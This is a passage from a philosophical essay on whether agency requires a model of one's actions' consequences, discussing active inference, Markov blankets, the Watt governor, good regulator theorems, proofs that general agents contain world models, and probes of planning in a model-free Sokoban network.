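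Friston and colleagues define sentient behaviour as "the capacity to generate appropriate responses to sensory perturbations", as opposed to merely reacting. Although "sentient" usually means capable of feeling, this definition doesn't mention experience. A program that computed G for two patches of ground would behave sentiently in their sense whether or not it felt anything. They leave open whether a theory of this kind could explain what experience is like. Their conclusion nevertheless describes sentient agents as "aware of the consequences of their actions", which goes beyond the definition if "aware" has its ordinary meaning.

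They also, oddly, list KL control as reactive. This engineering method applies when the current state is certain, and selects the action whose anticipated states diverge least from the preferred ones. The small animal choosing between two unambiguous patches does this too, so it would count as reactive even though its choice reverses when its predictions do. Yet they define reactive behaviour as involving no anticipation of what action will bring about. They seem to be combining two tests, one for predicting consequences and another for taking uncertainty into account. Only the first bears on the requirement for a model of consequences, and by that test KL control is not reactive.

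### Strange particles

A system might predict how its sensations depend on its movements without representing those movements as its own. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, describe systems of this sort. They use "particle" for anything with internal states and a Markov blanket, whatever its size. An inert particle has no active states. In an ordinary active particle, the active states can affect the internal states directly. In a *strange particle* they cannot, so the system's actions reach its internal states only through the senses. (The definition also requires that random disturbances to the particle be negligible.)

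The system must then infer its own actions as hidden causes of what it senses, just as it infers the weather. Similarly, someone whose arm has gone numb has to look at it to find out whether it has moved.

The paper gives the example of a fish that appears to an observer to search for food and swim towards it. According to the theory, the fish may only expect the water to carry it so that food reaches its mouth. Its muscles then produce the movement it expects, and it gets the food. The fish has no belief that it is causing this movement, though the paper allows that it could learn to connect signals inside itself with their sensory effects and so discover that it has some control.

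The fish resembles the creature in ideomotor theory that thinks of an outcome and moves without predicting what the movement will do. But a strange particle has beliefs about its own movements as well as the outside world, so its beliefs can encode how its sensations depend on those movements. If such beliefs guide what it does, it has the kind of consequence model required for agency, even if it does not recognise the movements as its own. According to *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024), a strange particle cannot infer that it is the agent of its actions, and a system that could do so might need beliefs about its own beliefs.

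Two simulations in the *Path integrals* paper show that being strange does not guarantee planning. In the first, the agent's expectations cycle through six states, each of which draws its finger towards a different point. Simulated reflexes move the arm to match, and the finger traces something like handwriting. This agent never compares one option with another. The agent in the second simulation does choose by predicted consequences. It calculates the expected free energy of each possible eye movement and looks wherever it would learn most about whether a face is upright, inverted or rotated.

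### Whether the bright line defines agency

Friston and his co-authors use the line between reactive behaviour and planning mainly to distinguish simpler agents from more complex ones. The 2023 paper refers to "agents with reactive behaviours" and treats intentional planning as a mark of more complex agency. *Path integrals* gives even less support to a strict boundary. It is deliberately vague about how far ahead a system's model must reach, allowing for systems that respond almost reflexively, as bacteria do when they swim along a chemical gradient, and for others that look far ahead and explore out of curiosity.

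Differences in foresight need not blur the line between systems that have a consequence model and systems that lack one. A planner that predicts one outcome from moving and another from staying has a consequence model, whether it looks ahead a year or a second. A thermostat that turned the boiler off early because the temperature was rising fast would also be anticipating the future in a small way, but it would lack a consequence model because it would not compare what would happen with the boiler on and with the boiler off. In the equations, the transitions either depend on action or they do not, even if biologists find this difference hard to detect in a real animal.

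A greater difficulty is that expected free energy can describe systems that never calculate it. The *Path integrals* paper proves that any active particle with negligible random disturbances will look as if it minimises expected free energy, and compares the behaviour of such particles to that of a thermostat. Da Costa and colleagues reach a similar result by assuming that an agent responds deterministically to its environment. They define agency as making and executing decisions, but explicitly leave the agent's mental representations out of their derivation. If thermostats are not to count as agents, agency must depend on whether the system itself predicts the results of its options and uses those predictions to choose, rather than on whether its behaviour keeps expected free energy low.

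Even if the line is sharp, reactive systems may still act. Burge, who counts the swimming of a paramecium as primitive agency, could accept all the equations and say that the line separates agents that plan from agents that don't. Pezzulo and colleagues come closer to the constitutive reading, since they hold that active inference yields sentient behaviour, which for them includes acting "with a sense of purpose", only when the generative model includes the consequences of action. But they offer this as an operational definition, which gives Burge no reason to change his mind. A defender of the constitutive reading still needs the main argument's premises about what it takes to behave for an end. Active inference provides a precise account of what a system without a consequence model lacks.

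### Where model-free learners belong

Friston and colleagues put model-free learners in the same lower category as the thermostat. Their example is Q-learning, which keeps a table with a value for every action in every situation and picks the action with the highest value. On the same two patches of ground, with a reward of 1 for warmth and 0 for cold, it would learn values of about 0.8 for moving and 0.3 for staying. The planner uses the same two numbers as probabilities of warmth. If a fever made cold preferable, the learner would at first keep moving, like the model-free controller that keeps pressing after its pellets have lost their value.

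The table also does not record which outcomes an action might produce or how likely they are. A value of 0.8 might come from an 80 per cent chance of a reward of 1 or from a guaranteed reward of 0.8, and the reward might be warmth or food. A consequence model must specify outcomes, so a simple Q-learner does not meet this requirement.

Classing the learner with the thermostat is misleading, though. The value 0.8 is a forecast of one consequence of moving, the reward, and it changes when moving is no longer rewarded. A thermostat has no such forecast and doesn't learn from the results of what it does. Anyone who agrees with the teleologists that a behaviour's past successes can make it behaviour for an end has reason to count the learner, but not the thermostat, as acting. The bright line puts both on the same side, so it doesn't settle this dispute.

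The 2023 paper also claims, too strongly, that reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, can explain neither sentient nor intentional behaviour. The paper itself acknowledges that model-based reinforcement learning selects actions after simulating possible futures. Such a learner gets its goals from a reward function instead of from preferences over sensations or hidden states, but it still chooses actions by predicting their consequences, so it belongs above the line as the paper defines it.

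Da Costa and colleagues conclude that any reinforcement learner meeting their assumptions behaves exactly like some active inference agent with an implicit model of outcomes and preferences. If a Q-learner meets those assumptions, an observer could describe it as a planner. When the feverish learner kept moving to the warm patch, the observer could say that it still preferred warmth. To decide whether the learner used a model of consequences, someone would have to examine how it produced the choice.

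## Having a model and being described as having one

With some ingenuity, an observer can describe almost anything as acting on predictions. Premise 3 would therefore be empty if describing a Q-learner as a planner were enough to give it a consequence model.

A system might have a consequence model in three senses. An *explicit* model is a separate part that the system uses when it chooses. A car's navigation system stores a road map and works out where each turn would lead. An *implicit* model is built into the system's structure rather than held in a separate part. The structure encodes how outcomes depend on what the system does, and someone could recover the model by studying that structure or the resulting behaviour. A practised cyclist starts a left turn by steering slightly to the right. She may never have noticed this, yet something in her nervous system may encode how the bicycle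 leans in response. An *as-if* model exists only in an observer's description. Someone could predict a stream's course by supposing that it wants to reach the sea and knows which way is down, although nothing in the water corresponds to this knowledge.

The requirement is that the system itself contain a model, so explicit and implicit models meet it and as-if models don't. Implicit and as-if models are often hard to tell apart, and the standard test case has become the governor of a steam engine.

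### The Watt governor

The Watt governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns a flywheel, which is geared to a vertical spindle. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a heavy ball at its end. When the engine is at rest, the arms hang straight down and the steam valve is fully open. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, moving a linkage that closes the valve. With less steam the engine slows, the arms sink and the valve opens again, until the speed settles.

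Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give the standard equations for the point of balance:

(spindle speed)² = g ÷ (l × cos ψ)

cos ψ = G ÷ k

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms, ψ is their angle from the vertical, G is the load on the engine, and k is a constant relating the height of the balls to the engine's torque. If the arms are half a metre long, the spindle turns about 60 times a minute when they are at 60 degrees and about 50 times a minute when they are at 45 degrees. The second equation means that a heavier load, which needs more steam, lowers the arms and slows the engine. Adding about 40 per cent to the load would slow the spindle from 60 turns a minute to 50.

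In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to attack the view that thinking is computation on internal representations. An engineer could have built a device that measured the engine's speed, compared it with the desired speed, calculated a correction and then adjusted the valve. It would need something to stand for the speed while it calculated. The governor doesn't go through these steps. The engine's speed and the angle of the governor's arms continuously change each other, and a few differential equations describe the whole process. The angle correlates with the speed, but so does the engine's noise, and van Gelder thought that calling the angle a representation explained nothing more about how the governor works.

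William Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed, because it stands in for the speed and so lets the valve respond appropriately. The two seem to have meant different things by "representation." But even if Bechtel is right, the angle represents only the engine's current speed, whereas a model of consequences would have to represent what the engine would do if the valve closed.

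### The governor as an active-inference agent

Baltieri and colleagues showed that the governor also fits the mathematics of active inference. They treat the angle of the arms as what the governor observes and the opening of the valve as its action. The generative model they write for it has two lines:

observed angle = hidden state + noise

rate of change of hidden state = −α × (hidden state − ψ₀) + noise

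ψ₀ is the angle at which the arms balance, and α is the rate at which the hidden state returns to it. They then assume that α is very large. The governor's estimate of the hidden state now goes to ψ₀ almost at once, whatever the arms are doing, so it can reduce its free energy only by bringing the arms to ψ₀. This gives a rule for action:

rate of change of action = −(effect of action on angle) × precision × (ψ − ψ₀)

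In the model, the precision represents how reliable the observations are. If the effect of action is sin ψ₀ and the precision is k divided by the flywheel's moment of inertia, the rule becomes the engineers' equation for how the engine's speed changes near the point of balance.

The consequences of action enter this derivation only through the effect of action on the angle, a number the modellers supplied themselves. Any positive value would make the feedback work in the right direction, and they chose sin ψ₀ for convenience, to match the known equation. The generative model doesn't include action, so this governor is reactive by Friston's bright line.

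Baltieri and colleagues conclude that looking for the generative model inside the governor would be "a category mistake", because the model's noise terms and very large α represent an observer's uncertainty and simplifying assumptions. They compare the model to Coulomb's law, which gives the force between two electrons without implying that either electron calculates its distance from the other. They also point out that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. Other mathematical models also fit the same machine, such as the dynamic causal model in *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models*.

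Defenders of the requirement therefore face a dilemma. If fitting an active-inference description is enough for having a consequence model, governors have one and the requirement excludes very little. Otherwise, the success of such a description in a rat or a person doesn't show that a consequence model is present. A defender might object that the governor's description is only reactive, but planning descriptions are also easy to apply, since even thermostat-like systems can look as if they minimise expected free energy. In *Path integrals*, Friston and colleagues present it as a merit of the free energy principle that it "dissolves the bright lines between physics, biology and psychology".

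It is much more plausible that the description is not enough, since it fits the governor only because the modellers chose their assumptions to make it fit. Baltieri and colleagues go further and hold that generative models are always tools for an observer and never representations inside a system, but the governor example doesn't show that. An astronomer really does predict where the sun will be, even though an observer could describe a sunflower as predicting it too.

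### Whether Markov blankets are real boundaries

The same question arises about the Markov blanket, which active inference relies on when it treats a system's internal states as beliefs about the outside. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue that the term has come to cover two different things. Judea Pearl introduced it in 1988 for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another. A variable's blanket is the set of other variables that, once known, make the rest of the diagram irrelevant to estimating it. Roughly, it contains the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Bruineberg and colleagues call this a *Pearl blanket*, and it is part of the model. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a boundary in the world, such as a cell membrane.

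They use the knee-jerk reflex to show what goes wrong when theorists treat a Markov blanket as an agent's boundary. The spinal nerve cells that make the leg kick may fire because the patient's brain sends a command or because a doctor taps the knee with a hammer. Once we know the cells fired, learning about the hammer makes a command less likely, so the hammer belongs to the command's blanket. If that blanket were the patient's boundary, the doctor's hammer would be part of it. This is a serious failure for a theory of agency, which has to distinguish a kick the patient makes from a reflex that happens to him.

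The blanket also depends on how much detail the modeller includes. If the diagram shows the stretching of the tendon between the hammer and the nerve cells, the tendon takes the hammer's place in the blanket. In an influential simulation from 2013, Friston modelled a "primordial soup" of particles that formed a clump with an apparent membrane. He treated the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and counted only the electrochemical influences between particles, although they also exerted Newtonian forces on each other. Different choices would have put the boundary elsewhere. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that the mathematics can't identify a real boundary without further philosophical premises. They argue that if real boundaries are those of systems that minimise free energy, Watt governors and the Earth's climate have them too.

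"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" distinguishes two research programmes. In *inference with a model*, an organism or a scientist uses a model to estimate something they cannot observe directly. In *inference within a model*, a theorist represents an organism and its environment together in one model and uses it to identify the boundary between them.

Some published replies defended a closer connection between blankets and the world. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcomed the distinction but thought it too sharp, and proposed a continuum from blankets as instruments to blankets as real boundaries. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, also challenged the article's view of blankets. Others argued that the criticism was too mild. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues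 that Friston blankets can't achieve what their proponents want, even if one accepts them as a theoretical construct. According to *There is no “inference within a model”*, the second programme has no viable instrumentalist version.

Virgo, Rosas and Biehl object on mathematical grounds that a loop of sensing and acting does not generally produce the independence that a blanket requires. Someone who looks at a cup and then shuts her eyes still has information about the cup that her eyes no longer carry. In general, the inside and outside of a system are independent only given the whole history of what it has sensed and done. The blanket condition is therefore least likely to hold for systems with memories, including any creature that has learned what its actions lead to.

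*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) is the reply closest to the question of agency. It distinguishes between inferring something from observation alone and inferring it by intervening. To learn what its own actions cause, a system needs a causal representation of both the world and its own boundary with it. A patient with such a representation could distinguish a kick from a reflex, which the blanket in the diagram cannot do.

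Settling where a system's boundary lies would not show that the system contains a model, though. A thermos flask, for example, has a real boundary but no model. Bruineberg and colleagues treat whether organisms really possess models as a separate question from their argument about Markov blankets.

### The enactive reading

On a view common among active inference theorists, an organism *is* a model of its environment, so it may be a mistake to look for a model that it *has*. *A tale of two densities* (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston, 2019) develops this view into an "enactive interpretation" and opposes philosophers who think of a generative model as a map in the brain. Such a map would have to resemble what it represents in a way that helps the organism act. The organism would also have to be able to use the map offline, away from the situation it describes, and to detect errors in it.

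Ramstead and colleagues argue that the generative models of active inference lack these properties and are best understood as control systems. The organism selects courses of action, and estimating the state of the world is only one step in that selection. The model therefore exists in how the organism controls its actions, rather than in an inner picture that the organism looks at.

*Neural representation in active inference* (Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues, 2023) supports part of this. It says that the hidden states in an organism's model need not resemble anything in the world. A man's belief that he is writing a sentence can guide his hand, although the force of his muscles is what physically moves it. But the paper also says that planning and imagination require the organism to generate observations it has not had, which looks very much like using a model offline. Friston co-wrote both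 papers, so this tension is internal to the theory.

The enactive reading is compatible with the requirement, because a model of consequences doesn't have to be a picture. Ramstead and colleagues still describe active inference as the "belief-guided selection of action policies". If that selection depends on what each policy would lead to, the organism encodes those consequences, even if only implicitly.

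Bruineberg, who favours an enactive approach, makes a similar point in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*. He imagines standing under a shower that is too hot. An honest scientist would conclude that the water is too hot and stop there. The bather's brain is more like a crooked scientist, who insists that the water is comfortable and changes the world until it is. Bruineberg says this requires an implicit model of how particular actions would change what the bather feels under that specific shower. The bather does seem to need such a model, but regulation alone can't be the reason, because the governor regulates too.

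### Four marks of a possessed model

Suppose the bather is in a hotel where the tap turns the opposite way from the one at home. She turns it the wrong way, the water gets hotter, and she turns it back. Now suppose a mechanic has fitted a governor's linkage backwards. When the engine speeds up, the rising arms open the valve further, and the engine runs out of control. Comparing the two cases suggests some tests for whether a system has a model.

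**The model can be wrong.** The bather's false belief about the tap explains why she competently made the wrong movement. An engineer could infer from the reversed governor's linkage that it falsely "believes" opening the valve slows the engine, but only by assuming that its goal is a steady speed. If its goal were to wreck the engine, the same linkage would express a true belief. Since the linkage fits either interpretation, the belief is the engineer's as-if model. (The next section examines proofs that a model can be recovered from competent behaviour.) There is a better case that the governor represents the engine's present speed. If its gears slipped, the arms would hang low while the engine raced, and on Bechtel's view they would then misrepresent the speed.

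**The model can run offline.** The bather can lie in bed and work out which way to turn the tap tomorrow. When the engine is stopped, the governor's arms just hang. If someone disconnects the valve and starts the engine, the arms still rise, but nothing in the governor represents what closing the valve would have done. A creature could meet the requirement without planning in bed, since it might foresee consequences only at the moment of choice. But to compare two options, it must predict the outcome of at least one that it doesn't take. Having a consequence model therefore includes some ability to represent what isn't happening, which makes this the most important of the four marks.

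**Damage to the model changes behaviour selectively.** If the bather forgot how taps work, she would still dislike the heat and could still turn her wrist. The governor has no part whose loss would have a comparable effect. Its arm length, gearing and linkage all help determine both the speed at which the engine settles and how the governor responds when the speed changes, so nobody could remove its "knowledge" of the valve and leave its "goal" intact. However, this test is biased towards explicit models. An implicit model spread through a whole nervous system might fail it, because any damage would affect much else.

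**The system revises the model after error.** The bather corrects herself after one burst of hot water. The reversed governor never does, and even a properly fitted one that slows from 60 turns to 50 under a heavier load stays at 50 for as long as the load lasts. But revision is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a model, since an animal could inherit a model that never changes, and a Q-learner revises its stored values without having one. A correction indicates a model if it carries over to a different goal. When the water runs cold, a bather who has learned what turning the tap does will turn it the other way, while one who has learned only to turn it clockwise will do that again.

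## Whether competent behaviour requires a model

The Watt governor shows that some competent behaviour does not require a model of consequences. On the practical reading of the requirement, competence without such a model is limited, because fixed rules fail once the world is too varied.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that all intelligent behaviour could arise from loops of sensing and acting, without a stored model. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he proposed that the world is its own best model. A robot crossing a cluttered room could plan a path from a stored map, but it would run into trouble when somebody moved a chair. If it instead steered away from whatever its sensors detected nearby and looked again a moment later, it would never need to remember where the chair was. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues think that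 model-free systems able to handle a wide range of tasks have largely supported Brooks's view, but they argue that such systems end up containing models anyway.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If that were true, Brooks would be wrong. Many people still accept the title as true. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for example, accepts that effective regulation requires an internal model, and counts a thermostat as having one, but denies that this has anything to do with consciousness.

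Conant and Ashby proved a narrower claim, in which a regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) summarises the theorem: among the best regulators, any that is as simple as possible must be a homomorphic image of the system. Roughly, this means it has one fixed response to each state of the system, though several states may share a response.

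A museum attendant, for example, has to keep the humidity in a display case steady while the weather outside varies between dry, mild and damp. The humidity in the case follows the weather when the vents are open and stays at 50 per cent when the case is sealed, so he does best by sealing it every day. His behaviour is then a model of the weather by Conant and Ashby's definition, because it assigns a single response to each kind of weather, even though that response is always the same and he may never have looked outside. If he sealed the case with a clip on some damp days and tape on others, for no reason, he would regulate the humidity just as well, but his behaviour would not be a model because damp weather would no longer have a single response.

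Richens and colleagues object that a constant policy like the attendant's can satisfy the theorem. In their view, the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. The outcome also doesn't have to be good, so an attendant who ruined the exhibits by keeping the case at exactly 90 per cent would count as an equally good regulator.

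Using the theorem to support the requirement raises a further problem. Even if the attendant responded differently to each kind of weather, his responses would match the weather. That match would not encode what would happen to the humidity if he did something else, so it would not be a consequence model.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that does cover every good regulator, including one that senses only part of its environment. In this version, an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses more. But the paper deals with cases like the museum attendant by allowing the model to be trivial, and the observer's interpretation means only that the regulator can be treated as if it had a model.

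### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues set out to prove the much stronger claim that the choices of a sufficiently versatile agent can be used to work out how likely each of its actions is to lead to each outcome. They describe the environment as a *controlled Markov process* with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability of the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken, and these transition probabilities never change. The agent always observes the present state in full, and it can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

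The simplest goals are to be in a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A *composite goal* can be achieved by completing any one of several sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine by a series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. The right choice depends on how difficult the repair is and how hard it is to find an engineer.

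An agent here is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It has a *failure rate* of δ if, on every composite goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest chance any agent could have. For example, if δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a certain goal 60 per cent of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 54 per cent of the time. This definition doesn't depend on how the agent works inside.

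The proof gives a procedure for estimating a transition probability. For example, suppose a robot stands at a stiff door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes and then swings shut. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can beep and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times, or flash a light and then push ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, and it has no deadline for returning to the door between pushes. The only choice that affects its chance of success is therefore whether to beep or flash, and the experimenter can stop watching once it has done one or the other.

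| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better first action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | flash |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | flash |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | beep |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | beep |

An optimal robot flashes for every k up to 6 and beeps from 7 onwards. The experimenter divides 7 by 10 and gets an estimate of 0.7. Ten pushes can only give an estimate in whole tenths, so a door that opened 73 per cent of the time would need more pushes. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 would also have to switch at 7. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate would be between 0.6 and 0.8.

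Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because each push involves getting to the door and pushing it, and then a result, while the beep or flash adds one more sub-goal. For goals up to depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that

|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at depth 51, which allows 25 pushes, and about 0.053 at depth 201, which allows 100. An agent that often fails can still give away an accurate model if its goals are long enough. With δ at 0.9, the guarantee of 0.053 needs a depth of 1,801.

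The paper also states that, for a small failure rate δ and a large depth n, the error shrinks as δ/√n + 1/n. The bound shrinks only as 1/√n, even for a perfect agent. Both results are correct, but they rest on different approximations. The bound comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the average and variance of the number of openings. It holds for any depth and any failure rate below 1, but it is loose. The faster rate comes from treating the number of openings as roughly normally distributed, which is accurate only after many pushes. A perfect agent switches at the median, which is always within one opening of the average, so after 100 pushes its choices give an estimate within 0.01. With P at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, the bound at depth 2,001 is 0.017, while the sharper calculation gives about 0.004.

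The procedure can miss rare outcomes. If pushing the door broke the robot's arm one time in a hundred, the error bound at depth 201 with δ = 0.1 would be just over 0.01. This is larger than the probability of the break itself, so the agent's choices might not reveal that it could happen. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, need not learn every unlikely transition.

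### The experiment

To test the idea, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on records of random movement through this environment. The records ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps, and ten agents were trained at each length. They then used a simplified version of the procedure to recover the transition probabilities.

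With more training, the agents handled longer goals and the recovered models became more accurate. At depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000. At every level of training and every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1. The theorem guarantees nothing at that rate, but the procedure still recovered a good model because the agents did well on average.

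The agents in this experiment were model-based, so it doesn't show that a model-free learner acquires a model. Each agent learned transition probabilities from its experience and chose the best course of action according to them. The procedure was given only the agents' choices, so it did recover something hidden from it, but the experimenters had designed the agents to have models. Errors in those models probably also explain why longer questioning stopped helping. For agents with 500 steps of experience, the average error was 0.157 at depth 50 and still 0.155 at depth 600.

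### Agents with only immediate goals

A second theorem in the same paper identifies agents that don't need a model, namely those whose goals must all be achieved at the next step. To be optimal, such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to produce each outcome it might be asked to bring about. If the left button turns on a light 90 per cent of the time and the other button 80 per cent, the left button is the best choice for light, and it would still be the best choice if the figures were 2 per cent and 1 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent put no limits on any single transition probability. In the extreme case, every action has the same effects, so every choice is optimal and the agent's choices are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

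Such an agent closely resembles the creature with only ideomotor links, which lead from an outcome to an action. It needs only a link such as "for light, press left". The theorem shows that a system of this kind can be perfectly competent within its narrow range without representing how likely its actions are to work. This counts against the view that all competence requires a consequence model.

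Longer goals are different because the agent has to compare whole courses of action. Suppose a robot can take one of two routes to a room and can push each door only once. The first route has two doors that each open 80 per cent of the time, and the second has one door that opens 70 per cent of the time. The first route works 64 per cent of the time, so the second is better. If the first route's doors each opened 90 per cent of the time, that route would work 81 per cent of the time and be better. Pushing is the best action at every door in both cases, so the robot cannot work out which route to take just from knowing the best action at each step.

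Agents with a single long-term goal, which include most model-free learners, fall between these cases. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) examines how much information an optimal policy for one goal contains about the environment. The policy contains some information, since each policy is optimal only in some of the possible environments, but some tasks plainly do not require a full model. For example, the stored value of 0.9 that keeps a rat pressing a lever records little more than that pressing has been rewarded. If a learner kept a separate table of values for each of a great many composite goals and did well on all of them, the tables together would determine the transition probabilities, even though no single table contained them.

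### Whether the agent uses the model it contains

The model that Richens and colleagues recover is more than an as-if model, because its probabilities match the true ones to within a known error. An observer could invent goals and beliefs to fit a robot that moved at random, but those beliefs would have no connection with how the world works. The experimenter also sets the goal, so nobody can pick one to suit the beliefs, as an engineer could with the backwards governor.

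Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) say they have proved that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan or for anything else. The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models*, but "contain" describes the result more accurately than "need".

An engineer could work out the right answer to each either-or goal about the door and store the answers in the robot as a list. The robot's choices would then reveal the door's probability to anyone who ran the procedure. But the robot would be like the driver who follows directions from someone who has a map. If somebody oiled the door, dozens of entries would become wrong, and the robot would have no single figure it could update to correct them all. Nothing in this robot predicts what a push would do, so no consequence model guides its behaviour.

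A defender of the requirement can reply that nobody could write the whole list. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, calculates that the number of composite goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A system of limited size that could handle all of them would have to work out its answers as needed, most obviously by storing the probabilities and combining them. This is a good reason to expect very versatile agents to use their models. The argument is weaker for agents with a moderate range of goals, because the proof needs only about as many goals per transition as there are pushes, and any computer could store a list of that length.

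The either-or goals also build much of the conclusion into the test. Choosing between "at most seven openings" and "more than seven" is betting on how often the door opens, so it is unsurprising that an agent that does it reliably has information about the odds. The maintenance robot's choice between the repair and the engineer shows that ordinary decisions can depend on odds too. But few animals face decisions that depend on the odds of everything they might do. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals would have needed such models if failure could kill them and they therefore had to get choices like these right the first time. That would explain a model of the dangerous parts of an animal's life better than a model of its whole world.

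### Extensions of the theorem

Cifuentes removes two of the theorem's assumptions, that the agent never chooses at random and that it fully observes the present state. If the agent can choose at random, its failure rate must be below 0.5 for the theorem to hold, because an agent that tossed a coin between beeping and flashing would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing.

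He also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent does not randomise. The experimenter can offer a choice between a run of openings and a run of failures, instead of a goal that covers every way of getting at most seven openings in ten. If a door opens 80 per cent of the time, an optimal robot will bet on seven openings in a row (probability 0.21) rather than one failure (0.20), but it will bet on one failure rather than eight openings in a row (0.17). Those two choices show that the probability of the door opening is between about 0.797 and 0.812.

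Cifuentes acknowledges an odd consequence of extending the result to partly hidden worlds. Even an agent that can't tell any state from any other must encode the transition probabilities to do as well as possible on these goals. It uses them only to place a bet with its first action. After that it can move at random, because with no deadline it will reach the door often enough in the end, and it may achieve its goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success. It can also fail if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of what is true, and goals about observations are the only ones an agent could check for itself.

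*World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent is not reliably competent, different models of the world can account for the same policy, so behaviour alone cannot identify the agent's model. It argues that general agents tend to be close to optimal only at bottlenecks, the transitions on which success depends, and that an observer can certify their models only there. A cook's behaviour might then reveal exactly how often her sauce curdles at a given heat but almost nothing about what would happen if she tipped it on the floor. Such a partial model would meet the requirement, which covers only the consequences that matter to what the system is doing.

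In the theorem, the experimenter tells the agent its task and extracts the model by varying that instruction. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) instead considers what a successful agent has to remember when it can rely only on its own past experience. Any information such an agent has about the world must be in its memory. This is closer to the situation of an animal, which receives no instructions.

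### Coping with a changed environment

The theorem about general agents keeps the world fixed and varies the goal. Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier varied the world instead, with the goal fixed. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, they ask what an agent that decides on partial information must know to keep deciding well after something interferes with the world.

A walker looks at a barometer before deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Low air pressure makes the needle drop and also tends to bring rain. She should still heed the needle if the climate becomes wetter, but not if a child has pushed it down. If she knew only that low readings go with rain, she would have no basis for treating the two changes differently. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all problems of this sort, an agent that decides optimally after every change in a large class must have learned which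 variables affect which, and how strongly. If its decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the causal model that one can extract from them is slightly inaccurate. The proof resembles the either-or procedure. One varies the probability that the child has pushed the needle and finds the value at which the walker's decision changes.

Richens and colleagues argue that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. If a barometer's needle and the weather always changed together, an agent could achieve any goal in that world without knowing whether one caused the other. The agent would need that causal knowledge if somebody could interfere with the needle.

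The causal theorem, though, is weaker evidence about consequence models than the theorem about goals. It assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the part of the world that matters to its success, just as carrying an umbrella does not affect the rain. The model it guarantees therefore describes how other things affect one another, but not how the agent's own actions affect them. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions in which actions do change the environment.

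### Planning inside a model-free network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks inside an agent, which none of these theorems involves. The agent is a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The network is model-free in the engineers' sense, meaning that nobody built in a model of the game or a procedure for searching through future moves. But it runs three rounds of internal computation before each move, and networks of this type play better when they have more time to compute, as a planner would.

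Bush and colleagues first trained *probes*, simple classifiers used to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, one probe had to predict whether the player would step onto it later in the game, and from which direction. Another had to predict whether a box would leave the square, and which way the player would push it. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Each prediction used only the activity associated with a single square, yet the probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. A probe that simple could hardly have solved the puzzle by itself, so the predictions were very probably in the network already.

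The predictions usually form connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the grid. In some examples, the network begins planning an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one before the player has moved along it. It builds paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Bush and colleagues also found that altering the activity that encoded a plan could make the network form and carry out a different one.

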